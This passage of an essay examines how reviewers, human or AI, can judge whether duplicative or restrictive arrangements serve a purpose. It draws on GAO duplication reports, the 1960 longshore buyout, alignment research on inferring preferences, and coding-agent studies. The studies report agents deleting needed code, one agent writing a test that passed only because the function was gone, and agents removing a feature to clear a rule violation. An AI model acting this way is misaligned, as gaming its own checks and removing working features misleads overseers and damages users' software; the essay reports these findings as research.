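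GAO's 2015 guide for reviewers does not automatically treat overlap or duplication as waste. Reviewers first identify similar programs and work out how they are related. They list the good and bad effects the similarity might have, then check these against evidence of cost and performance. Only then do they suggest merging programs, ending some or coordinating them better. GAO accepts that several agencies may need to work on the same problem if it is large or complicated.

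The evidence for the later steps is often missing. In 2011 GAO examined 47 federal employment and training programs and found that 44 overlapped with at least one other, but it could not establish how often the same person received the same service from two of them. Since 2004, only five of the programs had completed a study of whether they made a difference. GAO had good grounds to ask for better information and shared offices, but much weaker grounds to name programs for Congress to close.

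The ethanol tax credit was a much clearer case of duplication. For years the government gave fuel companies a tax credit for blending ethanol into gasoline, although another law already required them to use it. GAO's first annual report put the cost at up to $5.7 billion a year, and Congress let the credit expire at the end of 2011. Ethanol producers had reason to want both policies as a kind of backup, since one could survive the repeal of the other, but the public paid for that protection.

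In its 2025 report, GAO credited the whole series with about $725 billion in savings and additional revenue. This is stronger evidence than DOGE's claims about canceled contracts, because GAO counts a benefit only after Congress or an agency has acted. Not all of this money came from cutting duplication, since the reports also cover many other ways to save or raise money, including tighter federal limits on spending in states' Medicaid experiments.

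### What an AI could learn from job descriptions

An AI that compared the descriptions of every federal office could quickly do much of GAO's first step. It could find programs with similar goals under different names, which a search for matching words would miss. It could also identify where two laws require different agencies to serve the same people. The resulting list would be a useful place to start an investigation.

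If an AI reviewer ranked pairs of agencies by how similar their duties were, some of the best backups would be near the top, so the ranking would be a poor list of things to cut. A good backup does the same job as the original but shares as little else with it as possible. BART and AC Transit both carry passengers between Oakland and San Francisco. Each could back up the other because one used a tunnel and the other a bridge, a strike at one did not stop the other, and there were empty seats.

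An AI with access to operating records could do better. Suppose two services each fail on 10 percent of days. Over three years, they should fail on the same day about 11 times if their failures are independent and about 29 times if they have the shared cause in the first table, a difference large enough to notice. The AI could also check whether the two depend on the same power supply, software or labor contract, and whether either has room for the other's users.

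The records would contain little evidence about rare disasters. Three years of data from the early 1980s would not have included an earthquake like the one in 1989. Deciding whether two systems are separate also takes judgment. Downer describes how American and European regulators applied an identically worded rule on keeping an airliner's backup wiring apart. The Europeans read it more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process, so there are now two versions of the 747-400.

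Job descriptions are even less useful for judging effort and trust. They do not show whether the fraud investigators in one office have relaxed because another office is also looking, or whether employers would accept OSHA's penalties without an outside commission to hear appeals. An AI could ask the people involved, but each office would have a reason to say it was indispensable.

A second AI used to check the first may fail for the same reasons. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models that agree that a contract should be canceled may therefore be making the same mistake, especially if both read the same short summary and followed the same instruction.

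## The West Coast docks: buying out restrictive work rules

For years, union rules required shipping companies on the US Pacific coast to pay longshoremen, who load and unload ships, for work that nobody needed. The companies offered the union money to give up many of its rules, and in 1960 the union accepted. Critics of food aid and earmarks, by contrast, tried to end those benefits by voting them down.

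### What the rules protected

Until 1934 most West Coast longshoremen had no steady employer. Each morning foremen picked crews from the men who came to the docks, and could pass over anyone who complained. After a long strike that year, arbitrators set up hiring halls, run jointly by employers and the union, to share out the work. Strikes continued, and Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, counts more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 smaller local stoppages between 1934 and 1948.

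Many work rules came out of these disputes. Employers customarily had to put eight men in the hold at each hatch, and on some jobs four of them rested while the other four worked. A 1937 agreement limited each load in a ship's sling to 2,100 pounds. If cargo arrived stacked on a pallet, longshoremen might have to unload the pallet onto the dock and stack the cargo again before it went aboard.

An efficiency study would have classed nearly all of this as waste. The union saw the rules as job security because they spread the work among more men. In Cyert and March's theory of the firm, the extra wages would be a side payment for the union's cooperation. The load limit was partly about safety and exhaustion as well as jobs.

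Someone who read only the contract would have missed some of the work rules. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) had to cancel "unwritten but existing Union unilateral restrictions" as well as written terms and arbitrators' rulings.

### The agreement of October 1960

By 1957 the leaders of the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) saw that the rules were losing their value. High labor costs were sending coastal cargo to trucks and railroads, and the leaders feared that the government might impose worse terms. They informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had in the rules. In 1959 the employers put $1.5 million into a fund as a first payment, and the two sides spent another year negotiating the rest.

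The final agreement ended double handling and allowed heavier loads wherever machines or extra men did the lifting. The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four when machines moved the cargo, but stayed at eight for loading by hand. Employers could introduce a new method with the crew they thought it needed and argue about it afterward. In return, they promised to give dock work only to longshoremen and not to speed up the work of individual men.

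The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which brought the fund to $29 million. About $3 million a year was for early retirement, cash payments to long-serving men and death benefits. The other $2 million backed a wage guarantee. If new methods left longshoremen with less than an agreed number of hours a week, the fund would make up the difference in pay, but it would not cover hours lost to a fall in trade. The employers and the union could also jointly require older men to retire early.

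The longshoremen gave up their rules at the start and received the money over several years, so each side needed protection against the other. Trustees from both sides ran the fund. If longshoremen stopped work in violation of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the $5 million.

Fixing the total in advance also prevented arguments over how much the employers had saved. The employers spent 1960 to 1963 building an elaborate system to measure productivity, then abandoned it as statistically unsound. If the payment had been tied to that measure, the two sides could have argued over it every year.

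An auditor could have read in the agreement what the $5 million a year was buying, who was selling it and when the payments would stop. That made the bargain much easier to audit than an unwritten rule about rest breaks. The buyout was also a gentler way to end a bargain than the method Congress used for military bases, where a commission chose which to close.

### The price of one rule

The rule requiring eight men in the hold shows how such a price could work. Suppose four men could do the job just as fast if they gave up their long rests, and the hatch is busy for 2,000 hours a year. At the 1960 average labor cost of $4.13 an hour, the four extra men would cost employers $33,040 a year, so employers would pay up to that much each year to end the rule.

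The least the workers would accept depends on what they would lose. If the four who leave could earn $2.50 an hour elsewhere, each loses $1.63 an hour, or $13,040 a year for all four. The four who stay keep their wages but lose their rest time. If each values that time at 50 cents an hour, that adds $4,000 a year, so the workers would need at least $17,040 a year in total.

| Pay available elsewhere | Least the workers would accept | Most the employers would pay | Gain to divide |
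|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 an hour | $9,040 | $33,040 | $24,000 |
| $2.50 an hour | $17,040 | $33,040 | $16,000 |
| None | $37,040 | $33,040 | No deal |

In the middle case, an efficiency study would show a saving of $33,040 from ending the rule. More than half of that would come at the workers' expense, leaving a real gain of $16,000. The first figure could come from payroll records, but calculating the second would require asking the men about their other job prospects and how much they valued a rest. They would have good reason to exaggerate, as the bluffing legislator did.

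Early retirement could make a deal possible even in the last row. If the four men who leave have only three years left to work, the employers could pay their full wages for those years, at a cost of $99,120, and save $33,040 every year after that. This works because each man's stake in the rule ended when he retired, even though the rule might have lasted for decades.

The price was modest. The employers' labor costs were about $98 million in 1960, so $5 million a year was worth paying if it cut those costs by a little more than 5 percent.

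### Productivity, jobs and strikes

The economist Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969) is the main study of the agreement. According to Keesling, Hartman estimated that productivity was about 20 percent above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent above by 1964, mostly because the restrictive rules were gone. Max Kossoris reported an estimate in the *Monthly Labor Review* in 1966 that employers had gained $120 million after costs. If those costs included the fund, about a fifth of the total gain went to the workers through the fund.

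Keesling also reproduces the employers' own figures, which continue to 1977.

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (millions of tons) | 19.9 | 31.2 | 56.5 |
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Tons per hour | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Labor cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |
| Labor cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.31 |

These figures are a rough guide because they combine the effects of ending the rules, new machinery and changes in the kind of cargo. Most of the increase after 1966 probably came from containers, the large steel boxes that cranes move between ships and trucks without anyone handling the goods inside.

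The total hours longshoremen worked fell by about 11 percent from 1960 to 1962, then recovered and passed the 1960 level in 1965. By 1966 each hour of work moved 40 percent more cargo than in 1960, but total cargo had risen by 57 percent, so there was more work. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, so the guarantee paid nothing. In 1966 the unused money went to 8,726 longshoremen, who received $1,223 each.

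This was partly luck. If cargo had stayed at its 1960 level, 1966 productivity would have cut the work by about 6.8 million hours a year. The guarantee's $2 million would have paid for fewer than 500,000 hours at 1960 rates. Retirements would have absorbed some of the loss, but the agreement let the fund cut benefits if it ran short, and the longshoremen might have received very little for giving up their rules.

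Peace on the docks began before the agreement. The employers and the union changed how they dealt with each other after a strike in 1948, and the docks had no coastwide strike for the next 23 years. The improved relations probably made the agreement possible, and the agreement may have helped to prolong the peace.

### Workers outside the agreement

Only fully registered longshoremen, known as A men, could claim the fund's benefits. *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, an encyclopedia article, explains that partly registered B men were excluded and got work when the A list ran out. They were the first to lose hours if crews shrank, yet they got no compensation for the loss of rules that had helped create their jobs.

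People who might have become longshoremen also lost out. At the 1960 pace, moving the cargo of 1966 would have taken about 10.6 million more hours, enough for roughly 5,300 full-time jobs. Nobody negotiated for the people who would have filled those jobs, and the buyout was cheap partly because it paid only people who already had a claim. That does not make the agreement a mistake, since keeping rules only to create future jobs would have meant decades of needless work.

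Some longshoremen thought the union had sold its work rules for too little. Air Freight News reports that some critics believed the employers' president, Paul St. Sure, had manipulated the union's leader, Harry Bridges, but it concludes that both sides got what they wanted.

The next contract, in 1966, raised the top retirement payment from $7,920 to $13,000, so men who had stayed at work did much better than those who had already left. To discourage others from waiting for a still better offer, the negotiators reduced the payment by $83.33 for each month a man delayed retiring, up to $3,000 in total. The contract also dropped the wage guarantee.

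### Containers and the 1971 strike

Without the guarantee, longshoremen had little protection when work shrank again and hours fell by 19 percent between 1969 and 1970. Containers also created a dispute that the 1960 agreement had not accounted for. Workers could now pack and unpack the sealed containers in warehouses miles from the docks, and many of those workers belonged to another union, the Teamsters.

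The ILWU struck on July 1, 1971. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974) reports that the stoppage closed the ports for 134 days in total, with a break when a court ordered the men back to work. The dispute was also about pay, a new guarantee, and whether employers could keep the same skilled men instead of taking whomever the hiring hall sent. By the employers' count, workers lost $45 million in wages and benefits in the first 100 days, far more than the $29 million fund of 1960.

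The settlement included B men this time. It guaranteed fully registered longshoremen 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18. To help pay for the guarantee, employers would contribute $1 for every ton of container cargo that other workers packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port.

Freight companies that used Teamsters complained about that charge, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled it illegal. A government board set up to control inflation also cut the first-year raise from 72 cents an hour to 42. In 1960 the employers and the ILWU could bargain over rules that mainly affected the two of them. In 1972 they were also dividing work that outsiders already did, and a buyout is much harder when some of the people who could block it are not part of the negotiations.

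### The East Coast contract of 2025

Automation has since revived the argument over how many workers a dock needs. Later West Coast contracts allowed automated terminals, which the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) described in a letter as a continuation of the 1960 agreement. According to a report from S&P Global, a union released a video blaming automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach for the loss of about 600 jobs. The shipping company Maersk responded with figures showing that more longshoremen there had been paid for at least one hour of work. That count could rise even if the automated terminals employed fewer people.

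The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union, represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts. It struck for three days in October 2024, then settled on pay but not on technology. According to the Journal of Commerce (2024), the main obstacle to a deal on technology was a type of crane that stacks containers in the yard. Longshoremen operate these cranes from an office, and one person can run several at once.

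The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), argued in *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that such cranes had nearly doubled both the cargo handled and the hours worked at one terminal. The union's vice president, Dennis Daggett, replied that 95 percent of the cranes' work was fully automated and that the aim was "job elimination", as Recycling Today (2025) reports. Both could be right, since Pacific crews handled more cargo per hour in 1966 than in 1960 and still worked more hours. But some of the terminal's new cargo may have come from other ports, which would then have needed fewer workers.

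Union members approved a new six-year contract by nearly 99 percent, according to Fortune (2025). The top basic wage will rise from $39 an hour to $63. USMX's *Master Contract* forbids equipment that works without any human interaction, but it allows more of the disputed cranes. An employer that wants new technology must describe its effects and the jobs it will create before buying it. The employer and the local union then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they don't agree, the question goes to a national committee and, if necessary, an arbitrator. An employer that breaks these rules can owe $10,000 a day.

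The contract also requires at least one operator for each new crane when it is serving trucks and a ship at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written before the text was public, reported that existing cranes would get an extra job too, but the signed contract leaves their staffing unchanged.

The new staffing rule resembles the old requirement for eight men in the hold. Labor Notes reports that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 of these cranes. If one person could run three of them, a shift would need 12 operators, but the contract would require 36. At $63 an hour, the 24 extra operators would cost about $3 million a year for a single 2,000-hour shift. An efficiency optimizer could easily find that sum and would be right that the crew was larger than the work required. It would also need to know that the employers accepted the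 rule in exchange for permission to install the cranes. Unlike many of the old Pacific rules, this one is written down, in a contract that expires in September 2030.

The East Coast also shows what can happen when a buyout has no final payment. In November 1960, a month after the Pacific agreement, arbitrators in New York ordered shipping companies to pay up to $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed away from the docks. The money was meant to compensate longshoremen for lost work. The men who lost that work retired long ago, but the current contract keeps the royalty, along with two later ones of $1 each. Most members now see the payments as part of their income, so ending them would take another bargain. However, in 2015 the two sides cut the combined charges on Caribbean cargo at some southern ports from $5.10 a ton to 55 cents because the charges were making it hard to compete.

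### Bargaining over AI in 2026

Unions have begun to negotiate similar protections against AI. In October 2026, seven workers at a Washington bookshop approved a three-year contract that allows AI to enhance their work but not replace them, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* (2026). In November, the Teamsters said that about 1,700 workers at a Safeway warehouse in California had ratified a contract with automation protections, according to EconoTimes' *Teamsters Say 1,700 Stockton Safeway Workers Ratify Five-Year Deal* (2026).

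In 2025, the health-care company Kaiser Permanente negotiated a larger agreement with unions representing 62,000 workers. It gives workers a say in how the company uses AI. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* (2026) explains that the agreement involves them at every stage, from choosing problems for AI to designing the tools and training staff. Researchers who studied the negotiations found that workers were more receptive to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them about it. Such representatives might also be able to tell an employer why a seemingly pointless task exists, if they trust the employer not to use the answer against them.

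Some employers are unwilling to make such a deal. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) describes two unions that brought AI clauses into contract talks and an arbitration ruling that showed employers resisting such clauses.

None of these accounts describes an employer paying workers a fixed sum to give up a particular protection, as the Pacific employers did. Such a deal would be difficult now because neither side knows which tasks AI will be able to do by the end of a contract, whereas the Pacific employers could at least count the men in the hold. A ban on replacing workers is easier to agree on, but if AI takes over much of the work, the ban could leave people in jobs with little to do. The employer would then have a reason to offer to buy out the ban.

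## Whether an AI can work out why an arrangement exists

The Pacific employers learned what the dock rules were worth by bargaining with the union that defended them. An AI reviewer often has nobody to bargain with and must judge an arrangement from what it can see. AI safety researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a robot with an incomplete instruction must work out what else people would want it to leave alone. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposed that the robot could learn much of this by looking around, because people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.

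### Why the vase is still standing

In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot whose only goal is to reach the door will knock the vase over. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been taking care not to break it.

AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a room containing an elaborate house of cards. A visitor who had never seen one would still step carefully, because somebody must have worked hard to build it. Chesterton's argument about the fence is similar, but Shah and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation, so the evidence can be strong, weak or absent.

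The calculation starts with a list of things Alice might care about, such as vases, carpets and doors. Each has a weight, and θ stands for the whole set of weights. The state of the room when the robot arrives is s₀. The robot looks for the weights that make this room most likely:

p(s₀ | θ) = the sum of p(history | θ) over every history that ends in s₀.

The robot guesses a set of weights and works out how a person with those weights would behave. It then adds up the probabilities of every series of actions that could have produced the room. It adjusts the weights to raise the total and repeats this until the total stops rising.

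The method assumes that Alice chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good and nearly always picks the best one when the difference is large. If one action is worth d points more to her than another, she is e^d times as likely to choose it.

Suppose Alice has two equally long routes to a door, and one of them goes through a vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time, and the vase has a 6 percent chance of surviving four trips. If she would lose 4 points by breaking it, she is about 55 times as likely to go around it as through it, and it has a 93 percent chance of surviving. An intact vase is about 15 times as likely if she cares, so a robot that started out undecided and finds the vase intact should be 94 percent sure that she does. A vase in a corner that neither route passes would be intact in either case, so the robot couldn't learn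 from it whether she cares.

Finally, the robot adds the weights it has inferred to the goal in its instruction, with a multiplier that sets how much the instruction counts.

### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulated rooms made of squares. They compared it with a robot that only followed its instruction and with two robots that were also penalized for side effects. One penalty applied to any change from the room's original state. The other, called relative reachability, applied to actions that made other states of the room harder or impossible to reach.

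| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in the way | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries without being told to | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
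| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The robot with a penalty for any change immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a previously empty basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. In the battery test, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using the other battery, but from the state of the room it could infer that Alice had been willing to use batteries to keep the train going.

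The method also made mistakes about Alice's reasons. It gave carpets a small positive weight because her likely routes happened to cross them. In the battery test it inferred that she disliked batteries, because the room would have ended up nearly the same whether she wanted a running train or fewer batteries. Neither mistake did harm in these rooms.

The robot sometimes did better when it knew less. When it did not know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some that passed the distant vase. It then avoided the vase and stopped giving carpets a positive weight. Its results also depended on how long it assumed Alice had been in the room. It learned little if the assumed time was too short, while too long a time left it still avoiding damage but no longer valuing apples, because it inferred that someone who had gathered only two in all that time could not have wanted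 them much.

The researchers designed these rooms to show what the method could and could not do, so the number of passes is not a success rate. They also gave the robot a list of the things that might matter and complete knowledge of how the room worked.

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, relaxed some of these assumptions. Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds, so they trained neural networks to infer a person's last action and the state before it. Their program used these inferences to simulate backward from the observed state. It then simulated forward under its current estimate of the person's goals, and adjusted that estimate until the two simulations agreed.

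They tried this on simulated robots that already performed a task well, giving the program only 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of each. From ten snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" running forward, the program learned to run about half as well as the original. It learned to balance on the cheetah's front leg from a single snapshot, though it sometimes fell over. Jumping was harder to learn from one snapshot, probably because a cheetah in midair could be doing several things. A much simpler rule, to keep the robot looking like the snapshots, did better on some tasks, including running backward.

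It is easier to infer why an arrangement exists when it would rarely arise by accident. The reason for a budget line for a bridge is harder to infer, because the line could result from a traffic study, a traded vote or a clerical error.

### A budget is the work of many people

A budget resembles Alice's room in that it contains what people have put there and not removed. But Lindner and colleagues' method assumes that one person shaped the whole environment. They acknowledge that many people shape any realistic environment, each constrained by the others, and they expected that handling this would require new algorithms.

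In the example of the three legislators, the bill passed with a local project attached, although only the second legislator wanted the project. A reviewer that treated the legislature as one person would conclude that this person valued both the bill and the project. It would correctly keep the project, but for the wrong reason. If the second legislator retired and the successor supported the bill anyway, the project would no longer be needed, but the reviewer would still protect it. Like the robot that went on picking apples, it might even recommend building more local projects.

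The AI also could not tell what the project was for. The legislature gave up money to get a bill passed, much as Alice gave up a battery to keep her train running. A single budget could come from a legislature that likes bridges or from one that builds them only to pass other laws.

Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot dealing with several people could separate the goals everyone shares, such as not breaking vases, from the tasks each person is pursuing. It would then protect only the shared goals. This makes sense in a house, but in a budget it would remove side payments in particular, because a side payment is usually something one party wants and the others merely tolerate.

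A deeper problem is that a group may have no consistent set of goals. In the earlier example of three legislators trading six projects, for every package on offer, two of the three preferred another. No set of weights can describe these majority preferences, so a program that looks for one will give a wrong answer, however much data it has.

### Waste survives too

The intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it, because she would probably have broken it otherwise. But budget items often survive even when nobody cares about them. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with a man whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so its state does not show how clean he would like it to be.

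Suppose a government has 100 items that look wasteful and reviews them once a year. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how little an item's survival alone might prove.

| Cause | Items at the start | Chance of surviving each review | Left after five reviews | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side payment that still secures a vote | 10 | 95% | 7.7 | 14% |
| Captured benefit with a powerful protector | 10 | 95% | 7.7 | 14% |
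| Mistake that reviewers look for | 40 | 60% | 3.1 | 6% |
| Mistake that nobody looks for | 40 | 98% | 36.2 | 66% |

After an item survives five reviews, the chance that it is a side payment has risen only from 10 percent to 14 percent, and it is still no more likely to be a side payment than a captured benefit. Two-thirds of the surviving items are mistakes that remain because nobody looked for them.

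A reviewer could learn more from an item's history than from its age. If legislators tried to cut it and somebody got it restored, someone evidently cared about it. But the history can't distinguish a useful bargain from a captured benefit either. The duplicate catfish inspection program clearly had effective defenders, but that is little evidence of whether anyone got anything in return for it.

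Organizations may also accumulate arrangements for reasons that have little to do with anyone's goals. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* connects the growth of AI agents' instruction files to older research on how organizations create, revise and suspend rules. In that research, a rule's chance of changing can depend on its age. A reviewer would need to know how often rules usually change before concluding that people chose to keep an old one.

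### Penalties for side effects

Penalties for side effects are a more cautious approach, because the robot can avoid changing too much without understanding why something exists. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. The same year, Alexander Turner proposed a penalty for changing how well an agent could pursue other goals.

A penalty of this kind could protect a side payment. In the three-legislator example, the auditor expects to save 0.6 by cutting the local project. If every cancellation carried a penalty of 1, the auditor would leave the project alone and the bill would pass. But the same penalty would protect every useless item that wastes less than 1, even if the government had thousands of them.

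A penalty for lost options is more selective, but it might miss the loss of the second legislator's trust. Canceling a project looks easy to undo because the government can sign another contract next year. The trust may be much harder to restore, and a program can't penalize a loss it has no way to represent. The penalty would work better for some of the harms in the Veterans Affairs case, such as the loss of contractors' trained staff, if someone had given the program information about them.

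Penalties also depend on what counts as doing nothing. The farm bill expires unless Congress acts, and that deadline helps make the two sides negotiate. A reviewer penalized for any change in spending might recommend renewing everything automatically, which would be like breaking the toy train to keep it still.

### Treating an instruction as evidence

In "Inverse Reward Design" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its stated objective as a clue to what its designer wants. Designers usually choose an objective because it leads to good behavior in the situations they have in mind. The robot can therefore estimate which true goals would have made this objective seem like a good choice in those situations.

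In one example, a designer sets scores for grass and dirt for a robot that crosses terrain, but never thinks about lava. A designer who hates lava and one who doesn't mind it could both have written those scores. The robot can't tell which one it is working for, so if it is cautious, it will go around the lava.

This approach would probably have helped with some of the VA contracts. An official who asks for cuts to anything that does not directly support patient care is probably thinking of consultants and slide presentations. A reviewer that took this into account could check with the official whether the instruction also covered a clinic's internet connection.

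It would help less with a side payment, because a side payment does not look unusual. An official who tells the reviewer to find wasteful local projects is picturing something very like the second legislator's project, so the reviewer would have no reason to doubt that the instruction applied and would cut the project.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

In "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (2019), Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared an AI's objective to an employment contract. As *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarizes their argument, contracts and the objectives that developers train into models are always incomplete. Someone hired to move boxes will still walk around a vase that the contract does not mention, because laws, customs and other people's expectations fill in what the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that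 an AI would need some way to draw on these too.

This comparison fits side payments better than it fits Alice's room, because a side payment is often an unwritten term of an agreement between several people. A reviewer that had learned how Congress works might assume that a project added to a bill shortly before a close vote was put there to help it pass. But customs can also protect captured benefits. By custom, the parties divided earmark money 60-40, and members who wrote the spending bills got an extra share. An AI that learned to respect such customs could defer to the people who profited from them.

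More recent proposals rely on agreement. "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2025), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that developers should not try to align an AI with the preferences of one user or of humanity as a whole. It proposes that everyone with a stake in the AI's role negotiate standards suited to that role. For a budget reviewer, the negotiators might include agencies, legislators, contractors and taxpayers, and they could agree on which items the reviewer must ask about before recommending a cut. The dock agreement of 1960 shows why it matters who is invited to negotiate, because the partly registered B men had much to lose and no claim on the fund.

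Negotiating a standard for every decision would be slow. "Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment" (2025), by Sydney Levine and colleagues, suggests that an AI could estimate what reasonable parties would agree to, using quick rules for minor decisions and more careful thought for important ones. This could give a reviewer a principled way to decide how long to spend on each item. But what people would agree to under fair conditions can differ from what they did agree to. The third legislator, who lost 2.2 from the package, would have had good reason to reject it in a fair negotiation. An AI that imagined such a negotiation might leave out the side payment and lose the vote that the payment had secured.

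### Agents that clean up old code

Modern language models have far more information about how people behave than the gridworld robots did. Several recent experiments show how they handle things whose purpose is unclear. Most of these experiments use software, because old programs contain many lines whose purpose nobody remembers, and researchers can delete a line and run the program to see what breaks.

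*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on removing obsolete code from 34 open-source Python projects. The researchers took code that the projects' developers had deleted over the years and put it back into current versions, which made some tests fail. They also erased the project history, so an agent had to work out from the code itself which parts were still needed. On average, an agent had to find 257 lines spread over about 16 files.

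The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully succeeded on 23 percent of the 200 tasks. It deleted about three-quarters of the obsolete lines on average, but success required every test to pass. On the 113 tasks where some tests still passed at the start, the seven models broke something that had been working in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15 percent. In one case, an agent deleted a function that the program needed, then wrote and passed a test that checked that the function was gone. A budget reviewer would make a similar mistake if it measured its success by the number of contracts it canceled.

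The study also found the opposite problem. When the researchers asked three of the models to repair the program without mentioning cleanup, the share of obsolete lines the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. Agents may work around waste when nobody asks them to look for it.

These tasks were easier than reviewing a budget in one respect, because the obsolete code caused failures that an agent could detect. But they may have been harder than ordinary cleanup, since each agent had only an hour and no history to consult. None of the seven models came from Anthropic or Google.

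Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, tested agents that could read some of that history. Logging code records what a program is doing, which helps developers find faults but can also fill the records with noise. The researchers collected 387 cases in which developers had removed logging code and asked four agents, in eight combinations of agent and model, to do the same job.

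Nearly all the results were valid code, but only 11 to 20 percent removed exactly what the developers had removed. Depending on the combination, agents removed something the developers had kept in 50 to 65 percent of the tasks. Access to the developers' discussions and the message attached to the original change raised the match with the developers' removals by about 9 to 11 percent. Part of that gain may have come from hints in the message, since it describes the change the developers had already made. A budget reviewer would have no such message for a cut that nobody has made yet.

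A mismatch was not always an error, since the developers' choice was not the only reasonable one. Two researchers also had trouble with these cases. They read the code, messages and discussions for 735 removals, and in 8 percent the evidence was too thin to tell why the developer had made the change.

DoorDash, the delivery company, had much better results with a narrower task. Its engineers put new features behind switches called feature flags, and many flags stay in the code long after anyone needs them. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that an AI system produced usable changes for 45 of 50 outdated flags, at an average cost of $4.79 each. The system could look up each flag on the company's live experimentation platform, and its changes had to pass fixed checks. DoorDash tested its own system on a small sample, but the result suggests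 that agents can remove old things fairly reliably when a current record shows whether anyone still uses them.

### Deleting the feature to fix the fault

An agent may also delete something whose purpose is clear. *Fixed or Deleted?*, the study of agents repairing code that broke a project's rules, also counted how often they did this. Each of the 25 flawed changes added a small feature, and one way to end the violation was to delete a file containing the feature. The automatic checker some agents used could also warn them that they had deleted a new file, but the warning was off in some runs.

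| Runs out of 125 in which the feature was removed | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| With checker and deletion warning | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| With checker, warning off | 19 | 29 | 17 |

The largest model, working alone, removed the feature most often, so greater ability did not solve the problem. The deletion warning helped a great deal because it made keeping the feature part of the task. The study's author works for the company that sells the checker, but this explanation is still fairly convincing because the same checker did much worse without the warning.

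This is the failure described in the first section, where a reviewer misses the value of an arrangement. A budget reviewer could get a similar warning for any cut to an item on a list of known political bargains, but someone would have to compile the list first.

### What agents do when the instruction and the facts disagree

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) comes closest to testing the idea behind Alice's vase on current systems. The researchers gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, instruction files that conflicted with how 40 projects worked. Without further guidance, the agents nearly always followed the file when they wrote new code.

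In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file. These runs removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. The researchers then added one sentence that led agents to follow the code when it conflicted with the instructions. The share of the agents' choices that matched the existing code rose from about 4 percent to 91 percent, and neither agent rewrote any of that code.

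So a single sentence can make a current agent treat the existing state of things as evidence, without any of the 2019 calculations. But a sentence like that would lead the agent to protect bad arrangements as readily as good ones. The researchers knew that the instructions in their experiment were out of date, whereas in a budget review the spending itself may be out of date.

An instruction can also affect how hard an agent looks for a reason. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, tested wording that told agents to work efficiently by starting with the most likely files, opening others only when the evidence required it, making the smallest sufficient change, and stopping as soon as the work met the stated criteria. On clearly specified tasks, the wording did no measurable harm and cut one model's reasoning by about half.

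A follow-up experiment tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on eight new tasks, in 320 runs under several kinds of instruction. One task had an ambiguous specification, but a file elsewhere in the project explained what was required. Sonnet 5 failed this task in three of five runs with the efficiency wording and in none of five without it. The failed runs passed every test the agent could see but failed hidden ones because the agent had not opened the file.

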